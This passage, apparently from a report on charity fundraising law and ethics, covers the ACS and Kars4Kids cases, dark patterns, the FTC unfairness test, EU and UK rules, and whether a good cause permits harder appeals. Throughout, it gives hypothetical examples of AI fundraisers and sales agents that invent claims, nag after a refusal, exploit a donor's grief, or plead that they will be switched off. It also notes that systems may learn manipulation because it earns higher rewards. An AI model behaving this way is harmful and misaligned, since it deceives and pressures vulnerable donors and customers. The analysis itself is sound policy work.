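|---|---|---|
| Women's Cancer Fund | Gifts help pay patients' overdue rent and utility bills | $17,485 of nearly $14 million in 2017 |
| Foundation for American Veterans | It gives veterans financial assistance | $11,505 of more than $13.7 million in 2016 |
| United Breast Cancer Foundation | It offers free or cheap breast screening | $121,369 of more than $24 million in 2018 |
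| Kids Wish Network | It grants wishes to children with life-threatening illnesses | 4.7% of more than $43 million from 2016 to 2018 |
| Volunteer Firefighter Alliance | Its main aims include new equipment for fire stations | Nothing from nearly $4.6 million in 2018 |

Some of the claims were plain lies. Callers for five cancer charities promised pain medicine for patients, and none of the five provided any. The more instructive claims were partly true. Women's Cancer Fund did pay rent and utility bills for 70 women, averaging about $250 each. When donors asked whether their money would help locally, they heard a recorded answer that "it could help women in your neighborhood". This was literally true, but with only 70 recipients in the entire country, local help was less likely than a reasonable person would have expected. NonProfit PRO's *FTC, 10 States Take Action Against Operator of Sham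 Cancer Charity* reports that regulators later sued the charity itself, alleging that only about a penny of each dollar went to such help.

People inside the company understood that appeals should not exaggerate a charity's programmes. In 2015, a copywriter told one charity that she could focus on a programme that got 20% of donations but not on one that got 2%. She then kept writing appeals about programmes that got less than 2%. A compliance officer warned a manager about the Women's Cancer Fund scripts: "We can't overstate the aid."

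The copywriter's distinction is useful for AI fundraisers because an AI system could get it wrong without anyone being dishonest. The newsletters and web pages that such systems draw on describe the scholarship student or the rescued dog at length but seldom give the programme's share of the budget. A system that has only this material could easily tell thousands of donors that their money supports something the charity hardly pays for.

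ACS also used technology that imitated live callers. In at least 90% of its calls, an employee listened to the donor and pressed keys to play recorded clips instead of speaking directly, a method known as soundboard. Each operator usually handled three calls at once. In one opening clip, the caller joked that reaching the donor was harder than training her husband to pick up his socks, then introduced herself as Jessica. When no clip fitted a question, the operator could play one that began "Actually, I'm in training right now and don't have the answer to that". The recording offered to fetch a manager, which it said might take two or three minutes. A senior manager wrote that the purpose of this invented wait was "to give the consumer an easy chance to hang up".

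The recordings didn't imitate live conversation very well. According to the complaint, operators played the wrong clips, let recordings run over people who were speaking and left odd silences. Former operators said most people hung up or asked not to be called again once they realised they were listening to recordings. The FTC argued that every ACS soundboard call broke the rule on prerecorded messages, including calls to existing donors, because ACS didn't tell them how to opt out. Many states also require solicitors to give their true names, and the operator playing the recordings was not Jessica.

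In 2009 the agency's staff advised that soundboard calls might be lawful if they were virtually indistinguishable from live ones and an agent heard every word. They withdrew that advice in 2016. An AI voice can now respond to every word and sound natural, so it might have met the old condition much better than ACS did, and donors would have been less likely to notice that they weren't talking to a person. It also composes its sentences during the call, so "prerecorded message" is an awkward description of them.

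The FTC said when it announced the settlement that the defendants had collected more than $110 million through deceptive appeals. It obtained judgments for about that amount against most of them, but suspended most of what they owed because they couldn't pay. It collected $450,000 from one owner, smaller amounts from three managers, and the proceeds of a vacation home and a ski boat. The settlement permanently barred the owners and their companies from fundraising. Donors got nothing back because any money the states recovered was to go to legitimate charities with similar causes.

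### Kars4Kids and the missing facts

ACS made false statements, but Kars4Kids, a charity based in New Jersey, is a more difficult case because it told people almost nothing. It collects used cars and gives most of the proceeds to Oorah, an Orthodox Jewish nonprofit that runs summer camps, trips to Israel and a matchmaking service for adults. For two decades, Kars4Kids advertisements have consisted of a jingle that repeats a phone number and tells listeners to donate their car. On television, child actors aged about eight to ten perform it as a band.

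GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported on the lawsuit that followed. Bruce Puterbaugh, a Californian in his seventies, donated a 2001 Volvo after hearing the jingle "over and over". He thought the money would help needy children in California, and he never visited the website. After the car was gone, he learned about Oorah from a neighbour, a lawyer who then took the case.

After a four-day trial, Judge Gassia Apkarian of the Orange County Superior Court ruled on 8 May 2026 that the advertisements broke California's laws on false advertising and unfair competition. The charity's chief operating officer had testified that its main purpose was to help "Jewish kids and families throughout their lives", and that it had no working programmes in California except a backpack giveaway. *From Earworm to Courtroom*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the court found about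 60% of the funds went to Oorah. The judge also cited Oorah's purchase of a $16.5 million building in Israel.

In this ruling, the judge reasoned from the ads' net impression. Religion Clause's *Kars4Kids Violated False Advertising and Unfair Competition Laws* (2026) quotes her finding that the name, the young actors and the jingle together reinforced a belief that donations went only to children. She also found that donors would reasonably expect the children to include some in their own state. California's standard is "knew or should have known", so she didn't have to find that the charity knew it was misleading anyone. According to the Miami Herald, she called it a "material omission" not to disclose that the money also helped adults and families and that this help depended on religious affiliation.

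She gave Kars4Kids thirty days to stop airing the advertisements in California unless they audibly stated the charity's religious affiliation and the location and ages of its main beneficiaries. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that she also barred the charity from using pictures of young children to raise money that mainly funds adults. Puterbaugh received $250 for the Volvo.

In its reply, *Myth vs Fact*, Kars4Kids contests the ruling on nearly every element of the test. It argues that the advertisement makes no claim about which children the charity helps, and that a 30-second spot can't replace a website. It denies that a reasonable person would choose a charity by the religion of the children it helps. It also disputes the facts, claiming that Oorah supports about 2,200 school pupils, hundreds of campers and hundreds of children in California.

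The argument about religion is the weakest of these. Plenty of people give to a charity because it shares their faith, and others avoid religious charities, so the information would affect some decisions. The argument about length is also weak, since one sentence could hold all three facts the judge wanted and the jingle already repeats a phone number. Kars4Kids has a stronger point about California. The jingle doesn't mention the state, and a listener who hears a national toll-free number has little reason to assume that the money stays nearby. If Oorah helps thousands of children, the judge's suggestion that needy children don't receive the proceeds may also be too strong. An appeals court could uphold the finding about religious affiliation even if it rejects the one about location.

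On 4 June 2026 the California Court of Appeal put the order on hold while Kars4Kids appeals. A spokesperson told ABC7 Los Angeles that the charity would pursue "a broad appeal" (*Kars4Kids jingle can remain on airwaves in California after appeals court ruling*, 2026). News outlets had reported no decision by early December. The jingle can still run in California, and for now other courts don't have to follow the trial judge's ruling.

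### What states may not demand of a charity

Kars4Kids also claimed protection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. Judge Apkarian rejected the defence, writing that the government may regulate misleading commercial speech. The Supreme Court has protected charities more than that sentence suggests, and in four decisions over 23 years it set out what states may and may not do in regulating charitable appeals.

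The village of Schaumburg, Illinois, barred charities from asking for money door to door unless they spent at least 75% of their income on charitable purposes, which didn't include salaries or fundraising costs. An environmental group challenged the rule. It paid staff to do research and advocacy, so much of what the village considered overhead was the group's actual work. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down. It reasoned that people who ask for donations usually also explain and argue for a cause, so a limit on asking restricts that speech too. The village could instead punish fraud directly.

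Maryland tried a more flexible version. It capped fundraising expenses at 25% of the money raised, but let a charity apply for a waiver if the cap would stop it from raising any money. In *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984), the Court rejected this too, because high costs are a poor sign of fraud. A new or unpopular charity may have to spend a lot to find each donor, and a campaign designed mainly to inform people may bring in little money.

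Besides regulating fees, North Carolina then required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for anything, what percentage of the money they had collected over the past year had gone to charity. Although donors might well want to know this, the Court struck down the requirement in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) because it dictated what speakers must say. The Court also noted that someone who hears a low figure first will probably hang up before the fundraiser can explain it. The state could publish the figures itself, and the Court suggested that it could require paid fundraisers to say that they are paid. That suggestion is perhaps the closest precedent for laws that require an AI system to identify itself.

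In *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Court held that fundraisers have no constitutional right to lie about where the money goes. Its earlier decisions had seemed to leave states with little power over a fundraiser that kept nearly everything. Illinois had sued a company that raised money for a Vietnam veterans' charity and kept 85 cents of each dollar. The state alleged that callers had told donors a significant share would go to veterans, and one donor said she had heard a figure of 90% or more. The Court unanimously let the case go ahead, but made clear that neither charging a high fee nor failing to mention it is fraud in itself.

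ACS clearly falls on the punishable side of that line, since its scripts described programmes that barely existed. Kars4Kids is much closer to the line. In *Madigan* the Court stressed that Illinois had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraiser knew its statements were false and meant to mislead. Judge Apkarian relied on what Kars4Kids should have known, and on what it left out rather than on a false statement. In *Riley* the Court had also refused to treat a paid charity appeal as ordinary commercial speech. A higher court could reasonably decide that her approach gives a charity too little protection.

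There are good arguments on the other side. The North Carolina law applied to every paid fundraiser, honest or not, while the California order applies to one advertiser after a trial. Kars4Kids has also weakened its position by insisting that its advertisements offer car owners an easy way to dispose of a vehicle and don't specifically address people who are thinking of giving to charity. That makes the jingle sound more like commercial advertising, which gets less protection.

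If regulators must always prove that someone at a charity knew of a falsehood and intended it, a hospital will be hard to hold responsible when its AI fundraiser makes up a claim by itself. The hospital could even protect itself by not reading the transcripts. A "should have known" standard would give it a reason to read them.

### When no two donors get the same appeal

In a guide to its food advertising cases, the FTC says the first step in any deception analysis is to identify what the advertisement claims. Judge Apkarian could listen to the jingle in court, and the FTC could quote ACS's clips, but an AI fundraiser has no such fixed text. It might write ten thousand different appeals in a week, each read by only one person.

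Willis notes in *Deception by Design* that most ways of proving deception depend on having particular marketing materials to examine. A judge reads them, or an expert shows them to a sample of consumers and asks what they understood. In BRG's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), consultant Ceren Canal Aruoba argues that courts will need such surveys more as advertising becomes more personal. Surveys will help with some conversations but may be less useful for Margaret's. A researcher could show her exchange to three hundred people and ask what they think her money will buy, but the system chose its words for someone who had spent nine nights on that ward, so they may not understand it as she did.

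Door-to-door sellers have long adjusted their pitches to each buyer, and regulators have relied on training manuals, scripts and buyers' testimony as evidence. For an AI fundraiser, the nearest equivalents are its written instructions, the material it draws on and its training data. Regulators rarely had a complete record of human sellers' conversations, but they may have one for an AI fundraiser if the operator keeps it.

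It makes more sense to treat each fundraising conversation as a separate appeal than to treat the whole campaign as one advertisement. The number of misleading conversations should then count towards the penalty. Suppose a hospital's system has 10,000 conversations and in 300 of them falsely tells donors that every cent goes towards recliners. If the campaign counted as one advertisement, it would have misled 3% of its audience, and the hospital might argue that this is not a significant minority. That argument is poor because the idea of a significant minority exists to deal with readers who understand the same words differently, whereas these 300 donors all correctly understood a false sentence. If each conversation counts separately, even the shopping agent Javo's rare false claims of scarcity would leave some customers with a valid complaint.

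The reasonable-person standard is more difficult. A bakery that advertises Danish pastry to a whole city isn't responsible if a few customers think it came from Copenhagen. Software that learns from sales could find those few and offer the pastry mostly to them, without anyone at the bakery knowing why the campaign was doing so well. The FTC's rule about targeted groups partly addresses this, because it would judge the message by how a reasonable member of the selected group understands it. The rule works for a group that someone can describe, such as elderly widows, but it is harder to apply when the members have in common only that a model predicted they would say yes. If the group shrinks to one person, the test comes close to being whether the message misled her, which would make operators responsible for misunderstandings they could not have foreseen.

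But a conversation can also record what a donor believes. Kars4Kids could say that it never knew what Puterbaugh believed, since he only heard a jingle and dialled a number. Suppose he had instead texted with an AI fundraiser and written that he was glad his old Volvo would help poor kids in California. The system would have had his mistake in writing and a chance to correct it. If it had just thanked him and asked when to collect the car, a regulator could have learned from the texts what he had understood, without needing a survey.

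## Unfair pressure and the exploitation of weakness

Margaret's daughter objects that the hospital's AI fundraiser pressed Margaret after she had named a limit. The system told Margaret nothing false, so deception law is of little help to the daughter. American and European law has separate rules against pressuring people and against taking advantage of those who are ill, grieving or confused. These rules are harder to apply than the rules on deception, because almost any request for money puts a little pressure on somebody.

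### Giving because it is awkward to refuse

The economists Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier measured this pressure in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). They sent fundraisers door to door in towns around Chicago to collect for a local children's hospital or for a hazard research centre in North Carolina. Some households got no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Some of the flyers also had a box to tick for anyone who did not want to be disturbed.

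People who like giving can make sure they are at home for such a visit, while people who give only because they hate saying no can avoid it. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by between 9% and 25%. When it included the box, giving fell by between 28% and 42%, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10. The economists combined these results with a second experiment, in which they paid people to answer surveys at the door. They estimated that saying no to a fundraiser felt as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity was the local hospital, and $1.40 if it was the distant research centre. They calculated that the campaigns left the average household worse off, since even people who gave nothing had the discomfort of refusing.

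The dollar figures depend on the economists' model. Some of the missing donors may also have been willing to give, since a person can tick a box to avoid an interruption and still be happy to give $5 to someone already on the doorstep. But such a large drop in small gifts is hard to explain unless some people had been giving money to end an awkward moment.

A text message is easier to ignore than a visitor, and people may be less embarrassed to refuse software, but software can repeat a request at a cost of pennies. An operator could find out how much of its income comes from pressure by copying the experiment, giving a random half of its donors an easy way to skip the next request and comparing what the two halves gave.

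### The US test for unfairness

In 1980 the FTC explained what it meant by an unfair practice, and in 1994 Congress put a version of the explanation into law, as section 45(n) of title 15 of the US Code. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

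Imagine a furniture shop's AI sales agent offers a customer a repair plan for $15 a month. He says he doesn't want it. The agent texts him about it every day for three weeks, and on the last day he signs up.

Three weeks of irritation would not normally count as substantial injury, because the FTC says emotional effects do not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Making someone pay for something unwanted can, and the agency accepts that a small harm to many people may be substantial. The plan costs this customer $180 a year. If a thousand others gave in the same way, the shop would collect $180,000 a year from them.

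The shop's best defence is that he could have avoided the injury by blocking the number. The FTC expects people to look after their own interests, and it intervenes when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. Its 1980 examples are much more extreme than daily texts. One company's servicemen took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. At a dance studio, teams of salesmen wouldn't let a customer leave the room before signing a contract. The case against the shop would be stronger if the agent had ignored the word "stop", written from new numbers, or answered every refusal with another question. It would also be stronger if the agent had picked out customers who seemed confused, because the FTC's examples of unfairness include undue influence over highly susceptible buyers.

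The shop's repeated texts would be hardest to justify by their benefits. A reminder is useful to someone who forgot, and a second offer may suit a customer better than the first. But the twentieth text to a man who has said no has hardly any benefit, and the shop would lose almost nothing by stopping.

The test therefore probably covers an agent that makes refusal useless, but not one that asks again once or twice. Margaret could have ignored the hospital's second request and can still cancel, so her daughter's complaint would probably fail even if the FTC had authority over the hospital. The Telemarketing Sales Rule is stricter about phone calls. For-profit callers, including paid fundraisers, must stop calling anyone who asks them to stop, and they may not call repeatedly to annoy or harass.

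### Designs that make refusal difficult

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by hiding the way to refuse. In its largest case about such designs, the FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its paid membership. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent through confusing screens and had deliberately made it hard to leave. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. According to the complaint, cancelling on the website took at least six clicks over four pages.

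Shoppers who didn't want Prime sometimes had to press a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The FTC quoted internal documents in which Amazon employees called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

Amazon settled in September 2025, on the fourth day of a jury trial. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. Small individual losses can thus add up to a very large case. Amazon must now give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and let them cancel by the same method they used to join. Two executives must also comply with the order for three years (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon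 to pay $2.5 billion*, 2025).

Because the parties settled, the jury never decided whether the designs were unlawful. The FTC also relied heavily on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which is narrower than the unfairness test. It requires anyone who sells subscriptions online to disclose the terms, get the buyer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A shop whose AI agent signs people up by text would be wise to let them cancel by text too. The act covers goods and services, so a monthly gift like Margaret's probably falls outside it.

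An AI agent can do in conversation what Amazon's button did. It can answer "no thanks" with "So you'd rather the families slept in chairs?", or ask someone who wants to cancel for a reason and then argue against it.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of such designs in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). Nearly 2,000 American adults took what looked like a survey about privacy, which ended by offering them protection against identity theft. The first month was free, and after that the plan would cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The control group could accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, in which the screen recommended accepting and the alternative was a vague "Other options". People who chose it could decline only by selecting a statement that they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw an aggressive version, in which people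 who kept refusing had to sit through pages of information about identity theft that a timer kept them from skipping, and then answer a confusingly worded final question.

| Version | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark pattern | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 41.9% |

The higher price did not clearly change how many people accepted, which suggests that many of them were not weighing up the plan at all. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. Only the aggressive version made participants angry.

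Nobody paid for the plan, and people may be more careful when the bill is real. Each version also combined several tricks, so the first experiment can't show which of them raised sign-ups. In a second experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse were among the most effective tricks. The lack of anger at mild pressure matters most for AI fundraising, because an operator that watches only complaints and opt-outs would notice aggressive pressure but miss the mild kind, which more than doubled sign-ups. If an operator tunes software to raise money while keeping complaints low, the software could well end up using mild pressure without anyone having chosen it.

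### Aggressive selling in European law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, is the main European law on pressure selling. Under the directive, a practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without threatening force, in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. Unlike US law, the directive does not require the buyer to have suffered a substantial injury.

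A court deciding whether a practice is aggressive considers its timing and persistence, and whether the trader knew of and exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. EU Monitor, which summarises European legislation, gives a death or a serious illness as examples. This test comes closer to the ward volunteer's complaint about the anniversary text than anything in American consumer law. An operator that lets software act on a piece of information can hardly plead ignorance of it, so it would be a poor excuse for the hospital to say that only the software had read Margaret's messages and no employee knew about Tom. The hospital could more reasonably argue that one gentle text did not significantly limit Margaret's ability to decide.

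The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect. One is making persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media, which would cover the furniture shop's daily texts. Another is explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. The ban applies even when the statement is true. Whether a salesman will lose his job has nothing to do with whether the customer needs a vacuum cleaner.

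An AI sales agent could easily write that the company will switch it off if it misses its target. The wording of the ban on telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood depends on a sale doesn't clearly cover this, because the software is not the trader and a shutdown is not a loss of livelihood. A false claim of this kind would still be misleading if it affected the sale, and a true one would put the same irrelevant pressure on the customer. Operators would do best to act as if the ban applied.

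The directive is about products, so it is hard to apply to a simple donation. Britain kept and updated these rules after leaving the EU, and its official guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), states that a charity may count as a trader when it asks for donations. The British list of banned practices includes persistent solicitation and the plea about the seller's job. As an example of exploiting vulnerability, the guidance describes a funeral director's staff pressing a newly bereaved relative to buy a more expensive coffin to avoid bringing "shame" on the family.

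On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in it. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban dark patterns and that fines in cross-border cases could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not taken positions when the Commission published it. It is also unclear whether the act would do much about AI agents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions that need more thought.

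### The AI Act and significant harm

The EU's AI Act protects everyone, not only consumers, so it applies to gifts as well as purchases. Two of the bans in Article 5 are relevant to solicitation, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

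Neither ban requires the operator to have intended harm. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explains that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or learn them because they earn higher rewards. The ban on manipulation can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist, so open nagging may still be prohibited. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, so courts don't have to follow them.

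In one of the European Commission's examples, which resembles the hospital's anniversary text, a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The guidelines call this manipulation, in contrast to lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and helps people judge for themselves. Manipulation breaches Article 5 only if it is also likely to cause significant harm, a term the act doesn't define. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it adds to other harms.

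A single unwanted gift of $20 would almost never count as significant harm. It might if the donor had nothing left for food, or if the request caused serious distress. Margaret's case is less clear, because her monthly gifts take $408 a year out of her pension but she can cancel them at any time. A regulator would need to know much more about her finances before it could call the harm significant.

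It is harder to say whether many small losses can together count as serious harm. If an AI fundraiser manipulates 10,000 people into giving $20 each, they lose $200,000 in total. The FTC could treat that as a substantial injury, at least if a company within its authority were responsible. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effects on each individual should always be "material and significant". On the more natural reading, 10,000 trivial losses would not meet that standard.

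The threshold leaves a large gap. In the Chicago experiment, the gifts that disappeared when people could opt out were mostly under $10, so the threshold excludes the gifts that people seem most likely to make under pressure. It does have a justification, because Article 5 carries the act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and a regulator that imposed them for mild guilt trips would soon frighten honest charities too. According to the guidelines, consumer law has no such threshold. It can therefore deal with small cases in sales, but Europeans have to rely more on charity law and professional codes when the payment is a gift.

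### Olive Cooke and the British fundraising rules

Britain's fundraising rules changed after the death of Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old from Bristol who had sold poppies for war veterans since she was a teenager. She killed herself in May 2015. Newspapers blamed the many letters she received from charities. Her family did not, though they said the requests had got out of hand.

The Fundraising Standards Board, then the industry's own watchdog, found that 99 charities had her details and that most had got them from third parties. It estimated that they had sent her 466 mailings in 2014. That is fewer than five per charity, which no fundraiser would consider harassment, but together they put her under heavy pressure. AI fundraisers could make this problem worse. If each of those charities had used one to send her a monthly message, she would have received 1,188 in a year.

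A government-commissioned review led to the creation of the Fundraising Regulator, which opened in 2016. It runs a service that lets people stop a named charity from contacting them or a relative. A law passed the same year requires larger charities in England and Wales to report annually on how they protect the public from unreasonable intrusion, unreasonably persistent approaches and undue pressure to give.

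The regulator also publishes the Code of Fundraising Practice, which sets higher standards than the law. Fundraisers must not be unreasonably persistent or put undue pressure on anyone to donate. If someone clearly indicates that they don't want to continue, the fundraiser must politely end the conversation. Fundraisers must take account of the needs of people in vulnerable circumstances and must not exploit those circumstances. They must also refuse a gift if they have good reason to think the donor can't make an informed decision. The regulator can investigate and publish its findings, but it can't fine a charity.

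Under this code, the hospital's second request to Margaret would probably be acceptable, because she had said how much she could afford but hadn't said she wanted the conversation to stop. A careful fundraiser would still have thanked her for the $50 and not asked again. The anniversary text is more likely to be a breach, because the system chose the week for grief's effect on giving. A breach doesn't require a minimum level of harm, so it doesn't matter that the sum was small.

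The code applies to AI as well. Paul Winyard, the regulator's policy director, wrote in October 2026 that charities remain accountable for what they produce with AI, even when a supplier provides or operates the tool. In *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising*, he approves of a charity whose staff check every fact in an AI-drafted appeal, and warns against one that lets AI choose whom to approach without knowing how it decides. An operator that lets software choose the donor, the timing and the wording, and reads the messages only afterwards, if at all, is closer to the second case.

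### Vulnerability as a trait and as a state

People can be vulnerable because of a lasting condition, such as dementia or a learning disability, or a temporary one, such as grief, loneliness or confusion after surgery. An operator can keep people with a known lasting condition off a contact list, but anyone still on the list may become vulnerable later, for example when a spouse dies. Lawmakers have generally paid more attention to lasting conditions.

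| Rule | Lasting traits | Passing states |
|---|---|---|
| FTC unfairness policy | Highly susceptible groups of buyers | No separate category, though serious illness is an example |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Infirmity, age and credulity | A grave misfortune that the trader knows about |
| UK consumer law | Age, health and credulity | Circumstances such as mourning, divorce or losing a job |
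| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Age, disability and long-term poverty | Temporary unemployment or heavy debt, but not loneliness |
| UK fundraising code | Any vulnerable circumstance | Any vulnerable circumstance |

The AI Act leaves loneliness out of Article 5(1)(b) because anyone may experience it, and the same reasoning would exclude grief. This reasoning seems backwards for a system that corresponds with people for years, since it will often encounter states that anyone can experience. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, Article 5(1)(a) may still cover the exploitation of loneliness.

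Noticing weakness is acceptable in itself. A good human fundraiser notices when a donor asks the same question three times, and an AI system that couldn't detect such signs would be more dangerous. The system might detect that someone has given twice in a week and seems not to remember, or that a message mentions a funeral. It may then slow down, use plainer words, leave out the request or bring in a member of staff, but it should not treat the discovery as a reason to ask sooner or for more. British consumer law comes close to this position, because its test for a practice is the effect on a vulnerable group if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability.

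There are two good objections to protecting people in this way. First, it can be insulting. Many bereaved people want to give in memory of someone, and an 85-year-old with a sharp mind doesn't need a computer to approve a donation. Second, detection will often be wrong. Suppose that 200 of a charity's 10,000 donors are seriously confused, and that its system identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 180 donors who are seriously confused and 490 who are not, so almost three quarters of its warnings will be false.

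Both objections are reasons to choose a response that does little harm when the system is wrong. Refusing gifts from all 670 donors would be offensive and expensive. A week's delay and a friendly call from staff would bother the 490 very little and could protect many of the 180. The operator should also keep these warnings away from whatever part of the system learns to raise money, or that part may learn that confused people tend to agree to give. Under European data protection law, a note that a donor seems to have dementia is health data, and an organisation needs a specific legal ground to keep it.

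A system can exploit grief through timing alone, as the hospital's did, so leaving out detection doesn't solve the problem. An operator would discover such exploitation only by checking whether requests cluster around deaths, diagnoses or other bad news. If the hospital had found such a pattern, it could still have asked Margaret for a recliner. It could have asked her in March, when she first wrote about Tom, whether and at what time of year she would like to hear about projects on his ward.

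## Whether a good cause permits stronger appeals

The hospital's head of fundraising can give Margaret's daughter an answer that no furniture shop could. If the AI fundraiser had accepted Margaret's limit of $50, one more person might have spent the night in a plastic chair beside a dying relative. A charity that prevents deaths could make the same point with more force. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

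1. The people a charity serves have urgent claims to help.
2. Donors can meet those claims at small cost to themselves.
3. Stronger appeals raise more money.
4. The wrong that a stronger appeal does to donors is smaller than the good that the extra money does.
5. A charity may therefore press donors harder than a shop may press its customers.

The argument that a good cause permits stronger appeals matters only for tactics that wrong donors, such as encouraging undeserved guilt, asking again after a clear refusal or timing a request to catch someone in distress. A true description of a child with malaria doesn't need that defence, even if it is upsetting.

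### Where the argument is weak

The philosopher Peter Singer made the first two premises famous in 1972 with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, even if it means muddying their clothes, and Singer argued that people who can cheaply prevent deaths abroad have the same duty. Malaria charities can use this example, but San José State's athletics department, whose supporters also hear from an AI fundraiser, can hardly claim that donations to it save lives. Urgency therefore supports stronger appeals only for some charities, and it would also support them for a pharmacy that sells cheap insulin. The operator has to judge how urgent its own cause is, and most people who work for a cause think it is urgent.

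The cost to donors is small only if the people who give in have money to spare, and they don't always. Margaret lives on a pension, and people with less education were easier to sway in the dark-pattern experiment. Small costs also add up when many charities write to the same person, as they did to Olive Cooke.

The evidence that stronger appeals raise more money is mixed. Mild pressure greatly increased sign-ups for the identity-theft plan. But the shopping agent Javo sold only slightly better without the training examples that taught it rules of conduct, so restraint may reduce sales less than operators fear. Both results come from sales, and charities depend more than sellers do on people coming back.

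Suppose a charity's donors give $50 a year on average and 80% of them renew each year. Dividing the yearly gift by the share who leave gives $250, the total an average donor contributes before stopping. If a harsher appeal raises the average gift to $60 but lowers the renewal rate to 76%, the total is still $250. At a 75% renewal rate, it falls to $240, so the charity loses money overall even though the average gift rose 20% in the first year. Donors who leave in disgust may also stop trusting other charities, a harm that doesn't appear in the first charity's accounts.

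Some of the extra money may also come from other charities. If a donor moves $100 away from a charity that does twice as much good with each dollar, the appeal raises money but leaves people in need worse off. The Fundraising Regulator's *Behaviour when fundraising*, part of the British code, forbids fundraisers from encouraging donors to cancel a gift to one charity in favour of another. A harsher appeal can have the same effect without mentioning another charity. This objection is weaker when the charity that gains is unusually effective, as a malaria charity might be.

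The fourth premise treats the wrong to the donor as a harm to be weighed against the benefits. A donor can object that the money is hers and that she decides which urgent claims to meet with it. A defender of the argument will reply that a right to spend $20 as one likes is trivial beside a child's life. The child's life is a good reason for her to give, but it doesn't follow that a charity may make her give. Most people who think their neighbour ought to buy malaria nets would not steal from him to pay for them. If comparing harms and benefits were enough, it would justify theft and the lies that callers for ACS told, provided the money went somewhere useful.

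The premise is more convincing for minor discomfort, such as the awkwardness of refusing a fundraiser at the door. A good enough cause can justify causing many people that discomfort; otherwise, charities could never ask strangers for anything.

### The case for more restraint than a shop

One view is that charities owe people more restraint than shops do, because donors receive no product they can judge. Someone who buys a bad recliner can sit in it and send it back, but someone who pays for a recliner on a hospital ward may never see it, and their only evidence that it exists may be a message from the organisation that asked for the money. Donors to Women's Cancer Fund, for example, had no easy way to discover how little of their money helped anyone pay rent.

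The argument also applies to some purchases, since the buyer of a repair plan may not learn for years whether it is any good. It supports honesty more strongly than gentleness, because a donor can't inspect the recliner but can tell at once when somebody is nagging her.

The fundraising consultant and theorist Ian MacQuillin starts from the same difference between donors and customers but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. *Ian MacQuillin on donors' rights v beneficiaries' rights* (Lake, 2007) reports his argument that fundraisers should stop thinking of donors as consumers, because thinking this way pushes the people who need the money out of view. In other words, there is a product, but someone other than the donor receives it. That person can judge the product, and a charity could do more to pass the judgement on to donors.

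A better reason for restraint is that the same words put more pressure on people when they come from a charity. Refusing to fund a hospital ward can feel like letting a patient down, whereas refusing a repair plan disappoints a shop. In the door-to-door experiment near Chicago, refusing a fundraiser for the local hospital felt almost three times as bad as refusing one for the distant research centre. A charity with a moving cause therefore applies some pressure just by asking, and has less need to add more. It may raise more painful subjects than a shop has reason to, but it should be stricter about proving its claims and quicker to accept a refusal.

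### Trust, donors and philanthropy

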